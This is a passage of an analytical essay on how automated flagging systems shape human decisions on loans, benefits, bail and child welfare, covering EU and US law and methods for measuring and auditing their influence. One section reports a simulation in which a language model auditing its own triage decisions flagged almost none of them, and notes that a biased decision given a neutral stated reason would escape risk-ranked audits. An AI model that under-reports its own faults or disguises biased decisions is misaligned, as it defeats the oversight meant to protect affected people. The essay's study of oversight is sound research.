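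A score can also change how hard people work. Paravisini and Schoar ran a randomized trial at a Colombian bank in which committees decided on loans to small businesses. Committees that received a credit score made more decisions themselves instead of referring them to a manager. The effect was similar when committees knew they would see the score only after making a first decision. They could not yet have learned anything from the score, so they were probably preparing for their decision to be compared with it.

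The Costello experiment supports letting lenders' staff override scores when they have useful knowledge, but the German study shows the risk of giving them discretion when their pay depends on approving loans. Courts may also treat the score itself as the decision, rather than the officer's response to it, as the EU's highest court did in its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA.

### The case for screening

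An office that can examine only a small share of its cases has to choose which ones. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) argues that it can't ignore fraud, and that checking everyone before paying an advance would delay every honest claimant. Random selection would treat people equally, but it would delay more of them for each fraud it caught.

Suppose that 2% of requests are fraudulent and that flagged requests are fraudulent 2.9 times as often. If DWP examines 1,000 flagged requests, it will find 58 frauds and delay 942 honest people. To find as many through random checks, it would have to examine 2,900 requests and delay 2,842 honest people. Screening therefore spares about 1,900 honest people a delay. But if the model concentrates the remaining delays on older claimants or foreigners, those groups may be worse off than under random checks.

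Leaving the choice to officials would not make it neutral. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its staff's earlier decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with immigrant backgrounds because the staff had done so. The case is usually cited as a warning about biased training data, but it also shows that people were discriminating without any software.

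People can also be less accurate than algorithms. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared human and automated decisions in a randomized experiment at a US car lender, and found that loans approved by the algorithm earned about 10% more profit and defaulted less often than those approved by people. The algorithm made decisions itself rather than checking them, and profit is only one measure of a good decision. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that unaided loan officers would do better.

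An automated rule can also be easier to investigate and change. Elzayn and colleagues could simulate what would happen if the IRS looked for a different kind of error, which would be much harder with the private judgments of thousands of examiners. But they had access to confidential records that most outsiders will never see. DWP withheld its model's architecture, training data and scale of use from the public record, saying the information could help people commit fraud.

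## When the law treats a checking system as part of the decision

When an application is flagged, the claimant's legal right to an explanation or a fresh review often depends on whether the flag counts as part of the decision. Legislators and courts have used three tests to settle this: whether a human took part in the decision (a participation test), how much the system's output affected the result (an influence test), and what the system was built to do (a task test).

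The tests can produce different results for the same system. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. A model scores each one for signs of error or fraud and flags 500. A case handler investigates the flagged claims and refuses 30. The office pays the 9,500 unflagged claims without further checks.

### Whether a human took part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, safeguards apply, such as the right to contest the decision.

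Because of the word "solely", the rule depends on whether a human took part in the decision, and token involvement is not enough. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim would probably have failed this test too.

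The benefits office would probably pass this test because its case handler investigates each flagged claim. The 30 people she refuses would then get no protection from Article 22. The 9,500 payments that nobody checked look more like automated decisions than the refusals do, but people who get their money have little reason to complain. A test that covers only the final step leaves out how the model chose the 500 claims.

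Article 22 might still cover a delay. According to the GDPR's preamble, a decision "may include a measure", which could describe an automatic hold on a payment. If flagging a claim automatically suspends it and nobody looks at the claim for three weeks, the suspension could itself be an automated decision, provided it affects the claimant seriously enough.

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, so influence matters to some extent in the British test too. The new law is also more permissive, allowing organizations to make most automated decisions if they inform people and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the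 result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

California's privacy regulator is more specific about what the human must do. Its rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Because the rules apply to businesses, they would not cover a government benefits office, but they could cover a lender that uses a similar model.

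The UK's benefits department, DWP, hides its model's score from the employees who review requests for advances. This is one of the better safeguards against automation bias, but it fits awkwardly with California's definition because employees cannot interpret or review a score they never see.

### How much the output influenced the result

In 2023, the EU's highest court applied Article 22 to a company that does not make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman called OQ in court, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but said that the weight of each factor was a trade secret and that its clients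 made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defense. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the scoring was clearly automated. To decide whether a score affects people significantly, they relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

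The judges were concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges closed this gap by considering effective power as well as formal authority. Under their ruling, such scoring is also prohibited unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies.

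The ruling does not depend on whether a bank employee looked at OQ's file, so a score can still fall under Article 22 when a human makes the final decision. But the judges did not say how strongly the score must influence that decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. The ruling might not apply to a score that lenders often disregard.

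The SCHUFA ruling is harder to apply to the benefits office. The case handler refuses only 30 of the 500 flagged claims, or 6%, which is far from "almost all cases", so by refusal rate she does not draw strongly on the flag. But the office would have paid all 30 claims if the model had not flagged them, so the flag was necessary for every refusal. The ruling gives little guidance on which measure to use, because a bank has to decide on every loan application, whatever the score.

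The second measure better captures the power to choose which cases get examined. Suppose an honest claimant has lost a document, and the case handler would refuse 20% of such claims if she examined them. The model's flag then raises the claimant's chance of refusal from zero to 20%. The 2026 article *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* gives some support to a broad reading of Article 22. It argues that moving someone down a ranking changes their standing within a system and their future access to opportunities. A flag that moves a claim from immediate payment to a queue for investigation has a similar effect.

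Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, used a broader influence test. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, meaning their output helped make the decision and could change the outcome. The benefits model would easily meet that definition, since its output could change outcomes even if it rarely did. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law before it took effect, to allow time to reconsider it, so the 2024 wording is better treated as an example of an influence test than as settled law.

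California's civil rights regulator also chose a broad definition for its employment rules, which took effect in October 2025. The rules cover software that makes employment decisions or "facilitates" human ones. A tool that flags résumés for a recruiter could therefore fall under these rules but, if the recruiter reviews the applications properly, outside the state's privacy rules.

### What the later rulings added

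A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how her data had been used, in terms she could understand. Showing her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

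This would help a benefit claimant. If she learned that a recent change of address had triggered the flag, she could show that she had moved for an ordinary reason. But this right exists only when there is an automated decision, so she would first have to show that the flag counts as one.

Regulators have begun to enforce these rules. Austria banned an unlawful scoring practice in a case involving the credit agency KSV1870, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Austria also accepted that an energy supplier in the case could rely on the exception for contracts. In Hamburg, the regulator fined a company for failing to explain automated rejections properly. PwC Legal reports that SCHUFA has introduced a simpler scoring model and a free account where people can see their data and score.

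### What task the system was built for

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended task, so the test can be applied before anyone has used the system. Annex III of the Act lists tasks in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. A system intended for one of these tasks is normally "high-risk". This classification does not ban the system, but its provider, usually the company that developed it, must meet requirements for accuracy, human oversight and other matters.

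Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on this list if the system does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, interprets this exemption. In one example, almost identical to the benefits office case, a system flags applications that may contain errors or fraud, and a human case handler then investigates. The Commission considers this system high-risk because a flag can lead to "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal".

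This is close to the first premise of the argument for hidden decision power, which is that a flag changes the chance that someone examines a case. Neither the case handler's involvement nor her approval of most flagged claims exempts the system. The Commission says that human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a system was built, and that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring it. The Act itself requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

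A provider can claim the exemption only if its system performs one of four kinds of task. The draft gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Exempt task | Example that may be exempt | Example that is not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Flagging incomplete forms so that the office can return them | Labeling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
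| Detecting departures from past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Evaluating the recruiters whose decisions depart from the pattern |
| Preparing for an assessment | Listing the laws relevant to a type of claim | Answering legal questions about a particular person's eligibility |

Returning an incomplete form may delay a payment as much as a fraud flag does, but whether a box is blank is a plain fact, like a thermometer reading. Scoring or ranking applications requires a judgment about what matters, so the Commission does not consider it a narrow procedural task. This fits the fourth premise, that accuracy alone does not settle what to flag.

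The line for preparatory tasks is less convincing. A specific recommendation on a case is not preparatory, but the Commission would exempt a system that summarizes medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits. The Commission assumes that the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. If she is busy and reads only the summary, what the AI leaves out could determine her decision.

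Even a system that performs an exempt task is high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by predicting their behavior, reliability or financial situation. A model that estimates how likely a claimant is to commit fraud does this, so the benefits office could not use the exemption. A customs model that assesses shipments by their contents and route would not be profiling, because it evaluates goods rather than people.

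A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. Suppose a vendor sells one program that extracts data from applications, another that scores the applications and a third that sorts the queue. If their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission would judge them as one high-risk system. A part can remain exempt if it is genuinely separate and doesn't contribute to that influence.

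### Flags the AI Act leaves out

Annex III treats fraud flags differently depending on who uses them. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. According to the Commission's draft, this exception applies even if a lender later uses the fraud result in its credit assessment, as long as detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. Software for detecting money laundering is also generally outside the credit category unless it is linked to a credit assessment.

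A bank's fraud model would therefore usually not be high-risk, even if its flags freeze customers' payments, while a model that flags benefit claims would be. The Commission notes that people who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable. But a bank customer who cannot pay her rent because of a false alarm may be just as badly affected, and the task test protects people only from systems whose tasks are on the list.

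Content moderation is not on the list either. The EU regulates it through the Digital Services Act, which generally requires platforms that restrict a post to tell the user whether automated tools detected it. Users can therefore learn that a flag played a part, which bank customers and benefit claimants usually cannot. AI that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment is high-risk as a product, so the exemption for minor tasks does not apply.

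The way an office uses its system can change the answer under one test without changing it under another:

| How the benefits office works | Participation test | Influence test | Task test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case handler investigates each flagged claim | Human decision | Unclear: few flags lead to refusal, but every refusal starts with a flag | High-risk |
| The case handler refuses flagged claims in batches without reading them | Probably an automated decision | Strong influence | High-risk |
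| Software compares finished decisions with earlier ones, and an official reviews the differences | Human decision if the review is genuine | Depends on how often the official follows the flag | May be exempt if it profiles nobody |

In the second case, the case handler's behavior makes the system much more powerful, but the result of the task test stays the same because the system's purpose has not changed. Therefore, providers can predict the result, but a high-risk label does not show how much influence a system has in a particular office.

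### Does it make sense to exempt error-flagging?

The Commission's draft seems inconsistent about software that flags errors in finished work. It lists such software among the systems that may be exempt, but also says that improving finished work should not change anyone's rights or financial position, which correcting an important error usually does. If an official has miscalculated a claimant's income and the software flags the mistake, correcting it will change her benefit. The software leaves that correction to the official, but the system that flags claims for investigation also leaves the decision to an official, and the Commission considers that system high-risk.

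The rules for detecting departures from past decisions deal with this problem better. They allow a flag to lead to a different decision, but only after "proper" human review. According to the Commission, the reviewer must consider the original evidence as well as the flag, and the system should explain the discrepancy rather than just mark it. The system can compare a decision with earlier ones, but it must not propose a new decision.

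The experiments on automation bias suggest that a wrong flag can sway people even after they have made a decision. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County did better, probably because they had other information to check the scores against. An exemption is therefore safer for systems that flag arithmetic errors, which an official can easily verify, than for systems that flag judgments about a claimant's credibility.

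The system's error rate also matters. Suppose 100 of an office's 1,000 decisions are wrong, and software flags 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. If officials correct 70% of the flagged mistakes but also reverse a third of the flagged decisions that were right, they fix 56 mistakes and make 30 new ones, leaving 74 wrong decisions instead of 100. But if the software flags 180 of the right decisions, officials make 60 new mistakes, and the total rises to 104.

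An exempt system does not have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, so the provider may never have to show which of these situations applies. Unlike providers of high-risk systems, the provider also doesn't have to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, even though the exemption for detecting departures depends on good human review.

Comparing decisions with past ones can also preserve old mistakes. If an office has wrongly refused a certain kind of claim for years, the software will flag the first official who correctly approves one, but not colleagues who repeat the mistake. Officials who know about the checks may follow the old pattern in advance, as companies do with proxy advisers' guidelines.

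### Why regulators do not cover every flag

The main argument for exemptions is that most AI systems pose little risk, and treating them all alike would be expensive. The Commission says the list of high-risk tasks is meant to spare most systems in the eight areas an unnecessary burden. This concern is reasonable for checking systems in particular. If a small benefits office had to meet the full requirements before using software to look for arithmetic errors, it might not check for them at all, and claimants would be left with the mistakes.

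Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasons and register the systems in an EU database. Regulators can ask for the assessment and fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement for exempt systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept the requirement but reduced the information that providers must enter. It describes registration as "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

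The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The Commission says the exemption's conditions must be interpreted narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation on the draft closed on July 23, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

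The rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list will also start late, on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Only one of the standards had been published by October, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission says that systems in use before the rules apply are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless.

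A benefits office that already uses a flagging model may therefore have several years before the new rules apply to it. Until then, a claimant who wants to challenge the model's role must rely largely on the GDPR and national law. Article 22 of the GDPR will help her only if she can show that the case handler's review was a formality, or persuade a court that the flag itself was a decision.

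## Measuring and limiting a checking system's influence

A claimant who wants to prove that a case handler's review was a formality might ask how often the case handler rejects the system's flags. This override rate is easy to calculate but a poor measure of influence, because a low rate may mean either that the system is accurate or that the case handler isn't paying attention.

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that an outside audit found officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. How much the system influenced the results depends on how often officers would have reached the same assessment on their own. If they would have done so in 93% of cases, the system changed very little, but if the figure was only 60%, it changed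 the result in about a third of cases.

Managers can also keep the override rate low. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above.

A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A perfect reviewer would override those 50. A reviewer who overrode 50 cases at random would have the same override rate, but would correct only two or three mistakes and make about 47 new ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. That comparison would expose a reviewer who never overrides a faulty system, but it would not tell these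 two reviewers apart. Telling them apart requires checking whether the overrides were right, which is why *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends monitoring override quality.

### Withholding flags at random

The most direct way to measure a flag's influence is to have the system assess every case but show the decider its results for only a random subset of cases. The two groups of cases are alike on average, so any difference in decisions is probably due to the flag or to chance.

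*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk assessment tool recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw its recommendation in about half of the hearings. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% figure alone would overstate the tool's influence.

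| What the tool recommended | Share given cash bail when the judge did not see the recommendation | Share given cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Release without a deposit | 15% | 11% |

The overall share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the recommendations and 25.6% with them. The two kinds of recommendation pushed decisions in opposite directions, although the difference for release recommendations was smaller and could be due to chance. A court that monitored only its overall bail rate would have missed the tool's influence. The recommendations also did not make the decisions more accurate. The trial covered only one judge, but in *Man and machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) also concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

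A flag can also influence people without making them agree with it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could look up a risk score from 1 to 20. Children in this group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated the same share of reports as before and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in the family. Neither the override rate nor the number of investigations would have revealed this effect.

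Both trials randomized cases rather than people, so the same judge or social workers handled some cases with the tool and others without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that this can give a misleading result if people change as they get used to a tool. Suppose a doctor who has never had alerts notices 70% of deteriorating patients. After a year with alerts, she notices 78% when they are on but only 60% when they are off, because she now looks less carefully. A trial that switched the alerts on and off at random would find a benefit of 18 percentage points, but introducing them has raised the share she notices by only 8.

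Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomizing deciders instead. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Those who never have it are essential for testing the third premise of the argument for hidden decision power, because their work shows how much scrutiny unflagged cases would get without a checking system. But this design may need more deciders to give an equally precise answer. Of the 274 randomized trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated use.

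Organizations that can't justify withholding a warning about a sick patient can use regression discontinuity instead of a randomized trial. This method requires no experiment, but unlike a trial, it measures the effect only at the cutoff for issuing a warning, as Grimon and Mills point out.

### Planting mistakes

Randomly withholding flags measures how much a system influences decisions, but not whether people would catch its mistakes. An organization can test that by planting mistakes. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving a reviewer deliberately misleading information. Software already tests security staff who X-ray bags in a similar way. At unpredictable times, it adds a picture of a fictional weapon or other threat to the X-ray image, then shows the screener whether they caught it.

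Planting a wrong flag on a harmless case tests for commission errors, while planting a serious problem with no flag tests for omission errors. A reviewer could do well on the first test and badly on the second. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends regularly testing people without the machine, which would show whether they are losing the skill they need to check it.

These tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer accepts 12 of 40 planted wrong flags, the best estimate of their acceptance rate is 30%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 47%. Staff may also become more alert if they see many planted mistakes, so the result may not apply to an ordinary week in which mistakes are rare. Someone has to remove every planted flag before it delays a real person's payment or treatment.

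### Reviewing cases that nobody flagged

Someone has to examine unflagged cases to find out what a checking system misses. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims. Its model flags 2,000, and staff confirm that 1,000 of those are fraudulent. The office pays the 98,000 unflagged claims without further checks. An auditor then examines a random sample of 300 of these and finds no fraud.

This sounds reassuring, but if 1% of the unflagged claims were fraudulent, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be

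0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed fraud is about 1%. That still allows 980 missed frauds among the 98,000 claims. The model may have caught nearly all the fraud, or it may have caught only 1,000 cases out of 1,980.

When a sample of n cases contains no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. To lower the limit from 980 misses to 98, the auditor would have to examine about 3,000 claims and again find no misses. At 20 minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours instead of 100.

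The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every fraud. If the auditor catches only 80%, the original sample is consistent with about 1,200 misses. The sample provides little information about small groups. If 5% of claimants are recent immigrants, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and finding no misses among those 15 gives an upper bound of 18%.

The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. This will probably find more misses per hour, but the office must then correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall miss rate. The EDPS also warns that sampling often happens after a decision has taken effect, so it may come too late for the people in the sample and does not directly help anyone else.

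### Why a human reviewer is not enough

Organizations often treat the presence of a human as a remedy in itself, which the EDPS lists among several mistaken assumptions about oversight. Others are that reviewers have real authority to disagree, that explanations help them notice mistakes, and that reviewers can make up for a poor system. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when they received wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations.

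Reviewers may also share the system's faults or have other priorities. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research center with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS recommends that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organization should supervise the system as if it made the decisions itself.

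Checklists can hide these problems. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of possible checklist items, such as whether the reviewer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much and whether the reviewer has a stop button. An organization could tick both boxes without knowing whether the reviewer ever catches a mistake. Testing this directly gives better evidence but requires people who know how to run experiments.

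### Limiting the system's influence on decisions

A common recommendation is to have deciders judge a case before they see the flag, but the physicians who classified heart sounds did no better overall when they had to do this. The practice still helps measure the system's influence, because a record of both judgments shows when someone changed their mind after seeing the flag. However, people must do the whole task themselves each time, which takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save. Judging first also doesn't help a job applicant whose résumé the system never passes on.

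Another remedy is to make accepting a flag take as much effort as rejecting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for both, and checking a sample of acceptances for rubber-stamping. In the model of the Home Office caseworker, the extra effort would then be the same for either choice, so the caseworker would reject any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right.

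However, most recommendations may be correct, so most of the extra work would go into explaining routine agreement. If a caseworker accepts 90 of 100 recommendations and each explanation takes two minutes, explaining the acceptances adds three hours of writing. People may also paste in the same sentence every time. Dropping the required explanation for rejections would also equalize the effort, with less writing, but the office would lose information about why its staff disagree with the system.

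Independent checkers can limit the influence of any one system or person. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of problems will get past both. But if half of each checker's misses are problems that neither can detect, and the rest are unrelated, about 11% will get past both. Two models trained on the same data may therefore provide much less protection than two independent ones. A second checker also costs more and can raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases and the mistakes are unrelated, 19% of harmless cases will get at least one flag.

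The EDPS distinguishes between checkers who work in sequence and those who work in parallel without seeing each other's conclusions. A second checker who sees the first's verdict has time to reflect on it but may also defer to it. Working in parallel avoids that deference. Adding a second person does not always reduce errors, though. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone.

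Having people fully review a random sample of cases can catch mistakes that a selection rule would never send to them. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had AI score 3,408 papers submitted to the ICLR conference on ten aspects, then calculated where human judgment would add the most. Human judgments on three aspects (strength of evidence, originality and significance) predicted reviewers' average scores almost as well as judgments on all ten. But the selection rule never chose ethics for human judgment, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. If the AI misjudged an ethical problem, no person would check that judgment, and the AI might repeat the mistake across many papers.

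Tan and colleagues recommend full human reviews of a random share of cases and a rule that people always check matters such as ethics, safety and privacy. In their data, always including ethics required one more human judgment per paper and barely affected accuracy. These results are probably optimistic, because they took the human judgments from old reviews rather than asking new reviewers. Full reviews also take a lot of work, most of it on cases that turn out to be fine. The reviews directly limit the system's power only in the cases people review, and affect other cases only if someone acts on the findings.

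### When the auditor runs out of time

Every added check depends on someone having time to do it. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, tested this with a simulation of disaster victims who needed scarce hospital beds. An older language model, GPT-4o-mini, played every role. The patients in each pair had identical medical needs but differed in one other way, such as nationality or religion, so a different outcome within a pair revealed bias. In one version, a single AI made each decision and audited it. In the other, nine AI agents divided the work, and two of them only audited.

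The AI that audited itself flagged well under 1% of its decisions, while the separate auditors flagged 7% to 62%, depending on the policy they were checking. With enough time, the separate auditors reviewed all of the biased outcomes and recognized 81.6% of them as biased. When they could complete only one review per round, they reviewed only 65.6% of the biased outcomes. Their judgment barely changed, since they recognized 85.7% of those they reviewed. They therefore caught about 56% of all biased outcomes (0.656 × 0.857), and training them to judge better would have done little about the 34.4% they never reviewed.

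Arslan then had the auditors start with decisions that denied treatment or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute such as religion. Coverage rose to 91.7% with the same limit on reviews. The share of biased outcomes caught rose to 79.2%, although that improvement could be due to chance. The nine-agent version produced only 70 biased outcomes in total, so these percentages are rough. Other models might also behave differently.

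Reordering the queue moved some cases forward and others back without giving the auditors more time, so it is another selection rule. If an AI gave someone a bed for a discriminatory reason but wrote a neutral explanation, that decision would go to the back of the queue. An organization that ranks its audits by risk therefore still needs to review some cases at random, including ones near the bottom.

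### Limiting the people who configure the system

A second reviewer does not stop a manager from choosing a bad threshold. Publishing the threshold lets outsiders see roughly how the organization weighs false alarms against misses. But it does not reveal which cases the model will flag, and it can help people avoid detection. Money launderers, for example, keep cash deposits below the reporting limit. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing its error rates and the reasoning behind its threshold, while giving the exact threshold only to an independent auditor.

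Publishing a choice doesn't limit it unless someone has the power to reject it. Green proposes that government agencies justify in writing their use of an algorithm and provide evidence that their plan for human oversight works. They could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would constrain the people who buy and configure a system, rather than relying on the employee who reviews its flags to catch its faults. It would also delay useful systems, and the public could still approve a bad one.

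Regulators can examine choices that no single complaint would reveal. In 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited several companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations, according to its *automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026). It also followed up with organizations where it still had concerns.

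A right to contest flags gives some power to the people flagged. If they win, the organization has to correct their case, and repeated losses may persuade it to change the system. But each fresh review takes staff time, and an explanation detailed enough to help an honest person may also help a dishonest one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking that a different person re-examines the case. It also warns against treating few objections as a sign of success, because people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences.

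The right to contest a score may not apply evenly, even within one hiring process. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who carefully considered the high-scoring candidates but rejected those marked "red" with a click. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, so the rejected candidates should have stronger rights, but they may have no way of knowing how the manager used their scores. If the manager had reviewed these candidates properly, they might have had no special right to contest their scores.

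People who want to contest a decision also need evidence about their own case, which average error rates can't provide. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a method that changes a person's protected attributes, such as sex or race, and measures how much the score changes. On census data standing in for job applications, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when choosing cases by group membership. Barach counted people as harmed only if changing these attributes would have reversed the decision, so the result doesn't cover other mistakes or attributes the auditor left out.

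A right to contest the system's results helps little when the system misses a case. A patient whose cancer the software missed has no flag to dispute and may not learn of the mistake until much later.

### Records that only document influence

Public registers of AI systems are cheaper than most of these remedies, but they do not limit anyone by themselves. In November 2025, Canada published its first federal register, covering 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined every entry. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, but the entries rarely explained how they learned to interpret the results or recognize mistakes.

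Canada's border agency uses one of these systems to flag high-risk travelers and goods. The system draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other in the register, and produces ranked matches and security flags. The register gives almost no information about how officers review them, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads to an inspection. Das and colleagues write that such systems "decide what deserves attention" rather than deciding outcomes.

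Das and colleagues studied the register rather than the officers, so the border agency may have careful procedures that it didn't publish. But the gaps aren't limited to one agency. They cite another study, which examined 303 automated tools in Canada and found public government assessments for only 4%. They also could not find Chinook, a tool used in processing visa applications, under that name in the register.

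A register could be more useful if each entry stated what happens after a flag, how often staff reject flags, and what random reviews of unflagged cases have found. For individual decisions, Tan and colleagues recommend giving the decider a record of everything that no human evaluated. The decider can then ask for a fuller review before settling the case.
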